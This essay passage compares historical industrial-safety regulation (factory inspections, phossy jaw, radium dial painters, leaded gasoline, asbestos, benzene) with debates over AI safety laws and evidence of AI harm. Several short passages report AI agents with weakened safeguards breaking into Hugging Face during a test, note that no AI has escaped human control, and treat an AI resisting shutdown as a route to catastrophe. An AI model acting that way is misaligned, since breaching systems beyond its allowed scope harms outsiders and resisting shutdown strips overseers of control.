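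It seems reasonable to expect that a rule will cost less than its opponents say, and often less than the government says. This evidence doesn't show that a particular rule is worth its cost, because a rule can be a bad idea even if the forecast of its cost was four times too high. Britain's Red Flag Acts, which made early motor vehicles travel slowly behind a person on foot, are the usual example of a safety law that did real damage.

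### Randomly chosen inspections

The effect of enforcement on firms is hard to measure because inspectors usually go where there has been an accident or a complaint, so the workplaces they inspect tend to be more dangerous than others. California, however, chose some of its inspections at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces inspected at random with 409 similar ones that had been eligible for the same inspections.

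Levine (2012) told a committee of Congress that the inspected firms had 9 percent fewer injuries and paid 26 percent less in workers' compensation. The researchers found no effect on jobs, wages, sales, credit ratings or the chance of staying in business. This is good evidence against the claim that inspections drive firms out of business. A sample of this size could miss small losses, though, and the inspectors were enforcing rules that had been in force for years, so the study can't show what a new and demanding standard costs. Levine also told the committee that inspections save employers billions of dollars a year, which is a large extrapolation from 409 workplaces in one state.

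Earlier, several economists who studied OSHA's first years had found little or no effect on injuries. National injury figures are hard to interpret. Recorded injuries fell from 10.6 per 100 workers in 1973 to 7.5 in 1983, then rose to 7.9 by 1993. Part of the fall came because employers stopped recording minor cases that needed only first aid, and part came from a recession in which firms laid off their newest workers, who have the most accidents. The Office of Technology Assessment cites the economist Kip Viscusi, who concluded that OSHA's rules had reduced injuries in this period but warned that the finding "must necessarily be guarded". The gains were clearer for standards aimed at one hazard. Deaths from dust explosions in grain handling fell by nearly 60 percent after a 1987 standard.

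### What AI laws cost to obey

There are few estimates of this kind for AI, and the two best known, both for the EU AI Act, are far apart. When the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that complying would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to have the system checked. The total is 5 to 9 percent of the system's price. The same year, the Center for Data Innovation forecast that the Act would cost Europe's economy €31 billion over five years and cut investment in AI by almost a fifth. Its forecast applied a 17 percent overhead to AI spending in general. The researchers who had calculated the 17 percent objected that it applied only to high-risk systems, and only to firms that weren't already doing any of the required work.

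Nobody can yet say whose forecast was closer, because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest and hardly any firm has paid the full cost of complying. If costs follow the pattern of vinyl chloride and the ozone chemicals, the delay will make compliance cheaper, and the critics' forecast will look less accurate than it would have in 2026.

There is slightly more evidence for general-purpose models. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, saying the Code would throttle the development of frontier models in Europe, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Their signatures suggest that they did not expect the Code to ruin them, but they may have signed only because following it was cheaper than proving compliance with the Act in some other way.

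Opponents of S.B. 1047 mostly argued without numbers. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 note in the Washington University Law Review, surveys the objections to the bill and gives no figure for the one about high compliance costs. As a rough calculation, suppose that testing, paperwork and audits needed twenty specialists at $500,000 each, or $10 million a year. That is a tenth of the $100 million training cost of the cheapest newly trained model the bill would have covered. S.B. 53 reserves its heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The same team would cost the smallest of these 2 percent of revenue, and complying with that law would probably take fewer people because it requires no outside audit.

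S.B. 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the companies it covers have continued to release models. This is weak evidence against the claim that safety rules will ruin the industry, because the law requires little that the companies were not already doing. The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 should be the first substantial compliance expense.

### Start-ups and open models

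Critics of S.B. 1047 worried most about small companies and about developers who let anyone download their models. More than 140 start-ups signed a letter opposing the bill, and Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups, organized the letter. Large companies can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over far more revenue, so a rule that applied equally to everybody would favor them.

The bill covered a new model only if it exceeded both a computing threshold and a $100 million cost threshold, so falling prices would have narrowed its coverage. The law review note cites a projection by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that training at the computing threshold would cost about $155 million in 2024 and $31 million in 2029. A start-up training such a model in 2029 would therefore have been exempt. The note treats this as a flaw, since dangerous models would have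 been exempt too. An early draft also covered models that performed as well as the biggest ones, whatever their cost, but legislators removed that clause under pressure from industry.

The critics had a stronger argument about companies that adapt somebody else's model, because the bill covered some of them at a lower level of spending. They also feared that developers would stop publishing their models if they might be liable for what strangers did with downloaded copies. S.B. 1047 never took effect, so nobody can check whether it would have done this, and S.B. 53 provides little evidence because it dropped most of the duties that worried the critics.

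The EU's high-risk rules do reach small firms, because they depend on a system's purpose, not its training cost. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, defend the AI Act partly because it offers such firms help. Each member state must run a "sandbox", where a company can develop and test a system under a regulator's guidance and avoid fines if it follows the agreed plan. They expect the sandboxes to turn the burden into an advantage by giving firms legal certainty and customers' trust. That may happen, but for a firm of ten people, the time spent dealing with a regulator also costs money, and it is not clear that the Commission's estimate per system includes it.

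### Losing the lead to China

Opponents of AI regulation make arguments like that of Senior's mill owner with plans for the Tyrol. In August 2024 OpenAI wrote to the sponsor of S.B. 1047 that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. In February 2025 Vice President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". The most influential version of the argument in Washington is that if American companies slow down for safety, Chinese ones will overtake them.

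The owner in the Tyrol would have escaped the British inspectors and could still have sold his cloth in Manchester. Moving out of California would not have exempted a developer from S.B. 1047, which applied to any developer that did business in the state. The EU's Act likewise applies to any company that puts a model on the European market. A Chinese developer that wants customers in California or France has to obey the same rules there as an American one. In this respect foreign competition is a weaker objection to AI laws than it was to the Factory Acts.

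China also regulates its AI developers. Since August 2023 it has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to register their algorithms and, in many cases, pass a security assessment first. These rules are mainly about political content, so they are weak evidence that China would match an American rule on dangerous capabilities, but they do show that a country can put binding requirements on its AI companies and remain the main competitor to the United States.

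The objection is harder to answer when the contest is over the technology itself, including its military uses, because market rules do not affect a rival that sells nothing. Time then matters more than money. Suppose the American lead is six months and a law holds back each new model for thirty days of testing. If the company keeps working on the next model during testing, the public gets each model a month late but research hardly slows. If research has to stop for each test, twelve tests take about a year, twice the length of the lead.

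The textile mills and PVC plants are no guide to that second case, because OSHA limited the dust and gas in them but not how much yarn and plastic they could make. Most AI laws so far are of the same kind. In November 2026, California's advisers recommended a power to cap the use of AI in designing its successors. Such a cap would directly limit the pace of research, and if only one country had one, its companies could well fall behind.

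## The unproven-harm argument in occupational disease

Mill owners who held that an unfenced shaft was safe until it injured someone could count the injuries. Disease is harder to trace to a workplace, because a worker who breathes poisonous dust may feel well for twenty years and then fall ill in another town, while working for someone else. In occupational disease, the reasonable-sounding demand for proof of harm before any rule delayed regulation for decades at a time.

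### Why disease is harder to prove than injury

Occupational disease is hard to prove mainly because of latency, the delay between exposure to a hazard and visible harm. Suppose a plant hires 100 people a year, each of whom stays for three years, and its dust kills one in ten of them twenty years after they start. Nobody dies of the dust for the first twenty years. By then the plant has employed 2,000 people, and 200 of them will die of the dust even if the plant closes that day. An inspector who visits in the thirtieth year will still find 300 apparently healthy workers, because the people now dying left about seventeen years earlier.

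A crushed hand has an obvious cause, but a worker's lung cancer may come from tobacco, a previous job or bad luck. Researchers can usually show only that a group of workers had more cases than expected among similar people. This is quick when the disease is very rare, like the liver cancer that vinyl chloride caused. For a common disease, researchers have to follow hundreds of people for decades.

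The employer usually knows who worked where, for how long and with what, and often pays the doctor as well. An outsider has to find the workers one at a time. John Andrews, the secretary of the American Association for Labor Legislation, tried this with match workers in 1909 (Bureau of Labor Statistics 1910). Many of the women had married and changed their names, and some were ashamed of having worked in a match factory. Those still employed feared for their jobs. Workers who realized they were ill often left at once without telling even their closest friends why.

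Employers who made the unproven-harm argument combined four claims: nobody had shown any harm, any harm had another cause, the dose was too small to matter, or the subject needed more study before there was a rule. Any of these can be true. But a lack of known cases means little if nobody has looked for them, and almost every hazard could almost always use more study, so that need can't by itself settle when to act.

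### White phosphorus matches

Matches that strike on any surface used to contain white phosphorus. Particles got into workers' mouths, probably through decayed teeth, and slowly killed the jawbone. Surgeons often had to remove a whole jaw, and some patients died. According to Fischer, symptoms typically began five years after a worker started. *Phosphorus Necrosis in the Manufacture of Fireworks* (Ward, 1926) quotes a medical authority on cases that appeared long after people had left the trade. A Vienna doctor described 22 cases of "phossy jaw" in 1845. Few other diseases looked like it, so manufacturers mostly claimed that it no longer happened in their factories.

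British law required employers to report every case of phosphorus necrosis. According to the Daily Chronicle's *A Case of Phosphorus Necrosis*, a factory inspector named Vaughan told a court in June 1898 that the disease had killed six workers at the match company Bryant & May since 1893 and made eleven others ill, and that the company had told inspectors there were no cases. As late as May 1898 it assured an inspector that it knew of no deaths before the latest one. Meanwhile, its own doctor was treating the eleven and reporting on them every week. The official count rose from no cases in June 1897 to 13 in June 1898. The Home Secretary told Parliament that twelve of the 13 were old Bryant & May cases that the company had just reported (Hansard).

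The company's managing director admitted its guilt, but he said that making matches was safer than making bricks or weaving linen, and that the company would support a ban, according to Let's Look Again, a company-history site. In the Commons, a Liverpool MP suggested that modern machinery removed the danger and asked for an inquiry before any "drastic course". The Home Secretary could regulate white phosphorus but not prohibit it, so Britain tried stricter regulation for another ten years. Its ban took effect in January 1910.

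American manufacturers claimed that the disease had not been serious for twenty years. Alice Hamilton, the doctor who investigated lead poisoning in Illinois, had believed something similar. In a memoir quoted by Appalachian History's *The pitiful victims live in a protracted hell* (2017), she recalls that doctors had assured her American match factories were too clean to cause it. Then Andrews showed her his results. Government agents had visited 15 of the country's 16 match factories, talked mostly to managers and workers on the premises, and found 16 cases. Andrews went to workers' homes around three of the factories and found 82. One of the most modern factories had records of 40 cases over about thirty years, and 15 of those people had lost one or both jaws.

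The manufacturers were partly right, since better ventilation and machinery had made the work much safer, as Andrews agreed. Some were also ignorant rather than dishonest. One manager said his factory had used phosphorus for five years without suspecting any danger, until several workers fell ill almost at once. But Finland and Denmark, which had banned the substance in the 1870s, had not had a case in thirty-five years, while cases kept appearing elsewhere in Europe under even the strictest regulations.

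A harmless substitute for white phosphorus already existed. Andrews found that matches an American company had made with it still struck perfectly after four or five years, although some people had said such matches would not work in the American climate. They cost less than 5 percent more to make, but the company had stopped selling them because customers did not know about the danger and preferred the cheaper kind. In 1912 Congress put a tax of two cents per hundred on white phosphorus matches, which was high enough to end their manufacture after July 1913. Doctors still disagreed about how phosphorus killed the bone, but a ban did not depend on the answer.

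### Radium dial painters

From 1917 a company in Orange, New Jersey, later called U.S. Radium, employed up to 250 young women to paint watch and instrument dials with luminous paint. They shaped their brushes with their lips and swallowed a little radium each time. Coursey (2022), in *The National Bureau of Standards and the Radium Dial Painters*, describes Grace Fryer, who left the company in 1920 for another job and went to a dentist, Theodor Blum, in 1924 because her jaw was wasting away. Blum suspected the paint and named the condition "radium jaw".

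By then the company's president, Arthur Roeder, had hired the Harvard hygiene expert Cecil Drinker, who reported in June 1924 that radium was probably responsible for the women's illness and recommended precautions. Roeder answered that the women must have caught an infection outside the factory. According to Harvard School of Public Health's *Deadly occupation, forged report* (2013), he cited another report that contradicted Drinker's, refused to let Drinker see it, and threatened to sue if Drinker published. The state labor department received a version of Drinker's report in which "every girl is in perfect condition". After Hamilton discovered this in 1925, the Drinkers published the real report. The state ordered the company to carry out its recommendations, and the factory closed.

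Harrison Martland, the county medical examiner, provided the decisive evidence by testing dial painters for radium. In 1925 he and a colleague found radioactive gas in the breath of living painters, and Martland measured radium in the bones of one who had died. An infection could not explain these findings. In 1927 doctors exhumed the body of Amelia Maggia, who had died five years earlier, and found 48.4 micrograms of radium, about 500 times the limit that scientists later set for a living person.

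Fryer and four others sued in 1927, late enough for the company to argue that they had missed New Jersey's two-year deadline. In April 1928 the company's experts examined all five and reported no radioactivity. Two scientists working for the women found it in at least one of them. That November two of the company's examiners repeated the tests with an independent physicist and found radioactivity in all five.

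Some of the doubt was honest. Scientists knew that strong radium sources burned the skin and damaged the blood, but many doctors thought small doses inside the body were healthy, and the American Medical Association approved radium solutions as medicine until 1932. Herman Schlundt, one of the examiners who found nothing in April, had swallowed radium to see how fast it left his body. The company's chemist, Edwin Leman, "scoffed" when Drinker warned him about the sores on his hands, according to Environmental History's *Radium girls*, and died within a year. The company's lawyer also had a fair point when he got the women's expert, Elizabeth Hughes, to admit that she had never tested patients' breath before and could show only that radium was present, not how much.

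The claim that a small dose is safe has also held up better for radium than for most poisons. Researchers later measured the radium in 2,383 people, most of them dial painters, and all 64 who developed bone cancer were among the 264 with the highest doses. That does not justify Roeder's position, because he had no measurements and resisted the people who were making them. The National Bureau of Standards published a limit on radium in workers' bodies in 1941, but only as advice, and the Harvard article dates the ban on radium paint to the 1960s.

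### Leaded gasoline and Kehoe's rule

General Motors and its partners began promoting tetraethyl lead, which stops engines from knocking, in the early 1920s. Workers who handled the concentrated liquid at a refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, soon fell ill. Four-fifths of those affected had convulsions and five died, according to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*. The dispute that followed was about the danger to everyone else from breathing the exhaust. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson, who warned in April 1925 that poisoning would develop "so insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using leaded gasoline before the public noticed.

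At a federal hearing the following month, Robert Kehoe, a young doctor who worked for the companies, answered for the industry. He said the companies would stop selling leaded gasoline if anyone showed that it actually endangered the public, but that they should not abandon such a useful product because of opinions. Historians use the term Kehoe's rule for this demand that someone show a risk before the government limits it.

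A committee appointed by the Surgeon General looked for evidence of harm by comparing 252 drivers and garage workers, some of whom used leaded gasoline. It found no clear case of lead poisoning from the fuel, and in January 1926 it concluded that there was no good reason for a ban. Kehoe was right about the evidence available then. But the men had used the fuel for about two years at most, and the committee warned that longer and wider use might have different results. It asked for further research at public expense, but for the next forty years most of the research came from Kehoe's laboratory in Cincinnati, which the makers of the lead additive funded.

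Kehoe published a great deal and probably believed what he wrote. He argued that everyone naturally has some lead in their body, that lead is harmless below a threshold, and that the public was well below it. Part of his evidence came from a remote Mexican farming village where people had lead in their bodies although they had no cars, but they ate from lead-glazed pottery. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson estimated that the typical American carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead. Kehoe had seen little difference between the groups he compared because both had absorbed lead, though from different sources.

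The rule also had a built-in difficulty because lead lowers children's intelligence slightly on average, so no particular child has a recognizable disease. Researchers can find such an effect only by comparing children exposed to different amounts of lead, which is very hard when everybody breathes the same exhaust.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) abandoned Kehoe's rule in February 1972, when it proposed limits on health grounds. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, the agency read the Clean Air Act as not requiring "irrefutable evidence of harm". Few published studies supported the proposal at the time, and the official who drafted it had trouble finding scientists who would back it in public. The EPA issued the limits in 1973, and a federal appeals court upheld them three years later.

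The strongest evidence that much of the lead in Americans' blood came from gasoline appeared after the use of leaded gasoline began to fall. Between 1976 and 1980, the amount of lead used in American gasoline fell by about half, and the average level in Americans' blood fell by 37 percent in step with it. Much of the early reduction happened because new cars needed unleaded fuel to protect their catalytic converters, not for health reasons. Nobody could have shown the link as clearly while sales of leaded gasoline were rising.

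### Asbestos

Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers and that its particles looked like jagged glass under a microscope. In 1930 two British government investigators reported scarred lungs in about a quarter of 363 asbestos workers, and in about four-fifths of those with twenty or more years in the trade. Britain issued dust regulations in 1931, but they covered only the dustiest work in asbestos factories and not the fitting of finished insulation in ships and buildings.

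American companies knew about the British findings and wanted to control what further research was made public. In 1935 the president of the manufacturer Raybestos-Manhattan wrote to a lawyer for its competitor Johns-Manville that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". The following year several companies agreed to pay for animal experiments at the Saranac Laboratory in New York State, on condition that they owned the results and approved anything published. In 1943 the laboratory's director, Leroy Gardner, told them that most of a small group of mice that breathed asbestos had developed lung tumors. Gardner thought the experiment was too poorly controlled to prove anything and asked for money to do it properly, but did not get it. After his death the companies had the references to tumors removed, and the laboratory published the rest in 1951.

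Gardner's doubts were reasonable, since eleven mice from a strain that might have been prone to tumors are weak evidence. But the companies removed the result from the 1951 paper instead of publishing it with his caveats, which would have let other scientists repeat the experiment. Readers of the paper would have thought that the question had not come up.

Irving Selikoff, a New York chest doctor, avoided relying on the companies by using the records of the insulation workers' union, which listed its members and the dates they joined. He and his colleagues traced what happened over the next twenty years to the 632 men on the New York area lists at the end of 1942. Choosing men who had started so long ago allowed for latency, and the lists included people whom a survey of current workers would have missed. In 1964 the researchers reported 255 deaths, compared with about 195 predicted from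 national death rates. Cancer of the lung or its lining had killed 45 of the men, compared with an expected six or seven.

An obvious objection was that smoking had caused the men's lung cancers. Selikoff's group tested this on 370 insulation workers. Of the 283 who smoked cigarettes, 24 died of lung cancer within a few years, eight times the expected number. None of the other 87 did. Tobacco was part of the explanation, because asbestos was far more dangerous to smokers, but tobacco alone could not explain the excess.

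In 1970 a Senate committee estimated that 20,000 of 50,000 insulation workers were likely to die of asbestos diseases. The U.S. Supreme Court later cited this figure as an example of an unquestionably significant risk. OSHA set an emergency limit on asbestos exposure in December 1971 and a permanent one six months later. The asbestos companies' letters became public through lawsuits only in the late 1970s.

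| Hazard | Early warning | Evidence that settled the main dispute | Binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| White phosphorus | 1845 | Count of cases in workers' homes, 1909 | British ban from 1910; US tax from 1913 |
| Radium paint | 1924 | Radium in workers' bodies, 1925–28 | State order to one factory, about 1925; ban on the paint, 1960s |
| Leaded gasoline | 1925 | Blood lead falling with gasoline lead, 1976–80 | US limits, 1973 |
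| Asbestos | 1898 | British factory survey, 1930 (lung scarring); union cohort, 1964 (cancer) | British factory rules, 1931; US limits, 1971–72 |

With phosphorus and asbestos, most of the delay came before the decisive study. Governments acted within a few years of Andrews's count and of the British survey, and within eight years of Selikoff's paper. None of these studies needed new technology. Andrews knocked on doors and Selikoff used a membership list, so somebody could have done similar work a generation earlier. However, all four hazards turned out to be real, so these cases can't show how often such warnings are right.

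### The benzene decision

After 1970, how much proof of harm is enough became a legal question in the United States, and the Supreme Court answered it in a case about benzene, a solvent also found in gasoline. Benzene causes leukemia at high doses. OSHA had taken its legal limit for benzene in the air, 10 parts per million (ppm), from the American National Standards Institute. In 1978 OSHA cut the limit to 1 ppm.

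OSHA did this without showing that 10 ppm caused any leukemia. Its policy was to presume that no dose of a carcinogen was safe unless somebody clearly proved otherwise, and to set the limit as low as an industry could manage without being ruined. This put the burden of proof on employers, who could hardly meet it, since nobody can prove that a risk is exactly zero.

The evidence of harm at low doses was poor. In 1977 OSHA's research arm reported at least five times the expected leukemia among workers at two Ohio plants, where it said benzene levels had generally been below 15 ppm. That exposure figure was wrong, and OSHA had to concede that the study did not show leukemia below 25 ppm. The one other study, by the Dow Chemical Company, found three leukemia deaths among 594 workers, where 0.2 would be normal. Those three had apparently never been exposed to more than 9 ppm. But Dow's researchers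 cautioned that the men had probably worked with other suspect chemicals, and that nobody in a more heavily exposed group had died of leukemia. OSHA expected the rule to cost $266 million in equipment, plus up to $205 million in first-year running costs, and it would reduce benzene exposure for only 35,000 workers.

The Court struck the rule down in 1980 by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens's main opinion held that "safe" does not mean free of risk. Before OSHA issues a standard, it must find that the workplace poses a "significant risk" that the standard would reduce. The agency has to show that this is more likely than not, which put the burden of proof back on the side that wanted the rule. Only two other justices joined the passage on the burden of proof. Justice Lewis Powell agreed that OSHA needed to find a significant risk, but his main objection was that the agency had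 not shown a reasonable relationship between costs and benefits.

Stevens wrote that if, for example, the odds are one in a billion that someone will die of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water, the risk is clearly not significant. But if the odds are one in a thousand that regularly inhaling gasoline vapor with 2 percent benzene will be fatal, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant. He left the agency to decide about risks in between.

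An industry witness had testified that the old limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a working life of 45 years, that would be at most 15 deaths, or one worker in 2,000, which is half the risk Stevens gave as an example of one worth acting on. OSHA might have used this estimate to defend its rule, but it rejected the calculation and insisted that nobody could quantify the benefits.

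The benzene decision asks for less proof than Kehoe's rule did. OSHA does not need scientific certainty or have to wait for deaths, and it may use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists support them. Stevens also suggested that OSHA could require air monitoring and medical tests below the limit it chose, so that evidence would accumulate if the limit was too high. At the hearing he said, "If you win this case, somebody may die as a result", according to *Safety Law—Occupational Safety and Health—The Benzene Case*.

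Another law review comment, *The Significant Risk Test and OSHA's Attempts to Regulate Toxic Substances*, called the ruling a major setback for the agency. The ruling delayed OSHA more than it reduced the agency's authority. In 1987 OSHA issued the same 1 ppm limit, this time with an estimate of the risk. It calculated that 45 years of exposure at 10 ppm would cause about 95 extra leukemia deaths per 1,000 workers, nearly 200 times the industry witness's figure, and that 1 ppm would cause about 10. The employers had been right that OSHA's 1978 reasoning was inadequate, but their estimate of the danger was far too low.

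### Honest uncertainty and manufactured doubt

People can be honestly uncertain about a hazard, as the Surgeon General's committee was in 1926. Manufactured doubt is doubt that somebody creates or prolongs on purpose, by hiding evidence, altering it or preventing others from collecting it. Both lead to requests for more research, so they can sound identical in public.

The clearest evidence of manufactured doubt is a gap between what a company knows and what it tells people. Bryant & May denied having cases of phossy jaw while its doctor was sending in weekly reports on them. U.S. Radium had Drinker's conclusions when the state received a report that said the opposite. The asbestos companies paid for research and removed the findings about tumors.

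Industry funding and mistaken conclusions are weaker evidence of a scientist's bad faith. Schlundt consulted for U.S. Radium, but he had swallowed radium himself. *The Polluters* (Howard, 2011), a review of a book on the early chemical industry, notes that many of the scientists who enabled polluters were intelligent, well-meaning people who thought they knew best how to manage pollution. Kehoe's case is the hardest to classify. He published his data and said what would change his mind, but his laboratory did most of the research that might have changed it, and his employers profited as long as he kept his view.

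Dow's leukemia study is a good example of honest doubt from a company with a lot to lose. Dow looked for deaths among its own workers and disclosed the three it found. Its researchers gave specific reasons for caution, which others could check by finding out what other chemicals the men had handled or by following more workers with similar exposure.

Private letters are little help to a government that has to decide now, because they usually come out years later, when a court forces a company to produce them. Officials can find out sooner whether a company that wants more study will give researchers the names of former workers and the exposure measurements, and let them publish whatever they find. Roeder refused to let Drinker publish, and would not show him the report that was supposed to prove Drinker wrong.

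## The unproven-harm argument about advanced AI

Opponents of AI safety laws often ask lawmakers to wait for proof of harm, as the makers of leaded gasoline did. Whether that is reasonable depends on the harm. Some harms from AI are already happening, others have appeared only in tests, and the worst have only been forecast.

### The evidence by late 2026

Hacking is the clearest documented harm. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. But it said the attacks were faster and cheaper than before, not new types of attack. Deepfakes and AI-written misinformation also already exist.

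Tests of models have revealed other problems whose effect on people is harder to measure. Developers can fairly easily train a language model not to make openly hostile statements about a group of people, but *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites several studies in which such models still showed subtler biases. Tests like these show what a model does in the laboratory, not how many job applicants lose out because of it. Ren and colleagues, also cited there, found that many tests meant to measure harmlessness mostly measured a model's general capability.

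S.B. 1047 was mainly about harms that have not happened yet, such as an attack with an AI-designed weapon that kills large numbers of people. No AI system has permanently escaped human control either. The evidence that these harms could happen consists of reasoning, test results and smaller incidents.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was a documented hack of a real company, but as evidence that people could lose control of AI it is closer to a test result, because the agents were running with weakened safeguards. When Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047 in September 2024, events like this had only been forecast, so a description of the evidence that was accurate then may now be out of date.

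### The case for waiting

In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve". He also agreed with the bill's supporters that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024). But he would not accept a law without "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, which presumably means data on how their abilities are growing and where that leads. He seems to have expected some of this evidence from the federal AI Safety Institute, which was then writing guidance on national security risks.

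The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied in a press release on the California State Senate website that leading AI researchers had helped to write it, and he rejected any suggestion that it lacked empirical support. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that Newsom's veto message called for safety protocols, the bill's main requirement. Both replies have some force, but Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had correctly told Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models.

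The most careful argument for restraint is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the researchers from whom Ng took his principle about applications and models. They expect AI to transform society over decades, much as earlier technologies did, and call this the median outcome without attaching probabilities to it. They argue that governments should make reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy and prepare for catastrophes through resilience, roughly the ability to absorb a shock and recover. They also warn that drastic measures to control superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal. Asked in his slides for a World Bank conference how prepared we are for catastrophic risks, Narayanan's answer was "We have work to do but we're on track."

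On July 13, 2026, a group that included sixteen Nobel laureates warned that AI could bring an economic transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution, and much faster (Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026)). John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, replied, "You must be kidding." He objected that policymakers were supposed to act "before they have any idea what they're doing" (Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026)).

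He gave his reasons the following week on the Cato Institute's podcast *AI Must We Act Now*. He argues that anyone who wants to regulate should first document a market failure, then show that the rule would fix it, and then consider how the regulators might fail. He thinks nobody has taken even the first step for AI. In his view, governments can respond to problems as they occur, as they did with airline safety, and acting early has drawbacks. By his account, vague fears held back nuclear power and genetically modified food for a generation, and established companies like rules that keep out competitors. If a regulator had to approve chatbots before release, he expects it would soon censor them.

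Cochrane was talking mostly about jobs and mentioned cybersecurity only in passing. Other dismissals are about different harms. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in 2024 that governments should keep their existing rules until they understand AI's "marginal risks", meaning the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford center on technology, called AI discrimination a problem that "really doesn't exist". Casper and colleagues quote both.

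| Who | Claim | Harm in question | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lofgren and others, 2024 | Little evidence that models cause mass casualties | Mass-casualty misuse | Forecast |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Society is on track to handle catastrophic risks | Loss of control, catastrophic misuse | Forecast, with some support from tests and incidents |
| Cochrane, 2026 | No sign of mass unemployment | Large job losses | Forecast |
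| Casado, 2024 | AI's added risk is still hypothetical | Any | Documented for hacking |
| Helberg | No massive evidence of discrimination | Biased decisions | Shown in tests |

People often use a good argument about one of these harms to oppose rules on another. FEE, a free-market foundation, objected that the economists wanted governments to address a risk that "has yet to materialize". That fairly describes mass unemployment, but not AI-assisted hacking. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online law journal, similarly notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

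The hacking case also meets Cochrane's first condition, that there is a market failure. Economists count harm to outsiders as a market failure because the people who cause it do not bear the cost. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test but suffered the break-in. Lawsuits may be enough to correct the failure, so the case doesn't prove that a new rule is necessary.

### What a clean record shows

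The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is weak evidence of safety. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. If each flight had a one in ten chance of failing, there would still be a 39 percent chance of nine successes in a row. AI's record is even weaker evidence, because Challenger was much the same machine on each flight, while developers keep replacing their models with more capable ones.

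Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of the median outcome has a related weakness. Even if it is correct, the case for a safety rule depends on how likely the bad outcomes are and how bad they would be. People buy smoke alarms even though their houses probably won't burn down. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that a technology's effects can arrive gradually at first even if it is unlike earlier technologies, but concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct anyway.

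Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, argues instead that every doomsday scenario is a long series of "if-then contingencies" and fails if any one of them fails. If a scenario needs five things to go wrong and each has a 50 percent chance, its chance is about 3 percent. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has long warned about AI, responds in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a survey of such arguments, that there are endless routes to a dangerous AI. With twenty independent routes of 3 percent each, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 47 percent. But the routes are probably not independent. If all of them require an AI that can resist being switched off, they mostly succeed or fail together, and the total is much closer to 3 percent, though nobody has measured any of these probabilities.

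Yampolskiy concedes that the evidence about future systems is weaker, since nobody can test a machine that does not exist yet. He uses "denial" only for rejecting the risks of existing AI, and calls doubts about future AI "skepticism."

In their book *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that estimating the probability of disaster from human-level AI is "not meaningful", because there is no past data to calibrate the estimate. They are right to distrust precise figures. But a legislature still has to decide whether to act, and one that waits is acting as if the probability were low. The lack of data doesn't support that assumption any more than it supports the opposite one.

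### Whether proof could arrive before the harm

The *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the choice facing governments an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may adopt rules that turn out to be useless or harmful. If they wait for strong evidence, they may be unprepared when it comes. The severity of the dilemma depends on how quickly the evidence would arrive compared with the harm.

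Cochrane's advice to "wait and see" is reasonable for unemployment. The US unemployment rate was about 4.1 percent when he spoke, and the government publishes a new figure every month. Researchers had already noticed an apparent decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, though the decline may have other causes. If job losses spread, the figures would probably show it while the government could still support people who had lost work. Waiting works less well for a weapon that kills thousands of people at once, because the first proof of the danger could be an attack.

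Cochrane observed that no regulator told Orville Wright how to set his flaps. Early airplanes produced evidence of danger without one, through crashes that were visible and killed only a few people each. AI-assisted hacking is fairly similar, so someone who accepts his reasoning should now be willing to discuss rules on it. The Adam Smith Institute's *We do rather love this debate over AI and regulation* sets a stricter condition, close to Kehoe's rule for leaded gasoline. It holds that people should be free to try everything, and that someone should "perhaps" do something about it "only if actual harm to others is proven."

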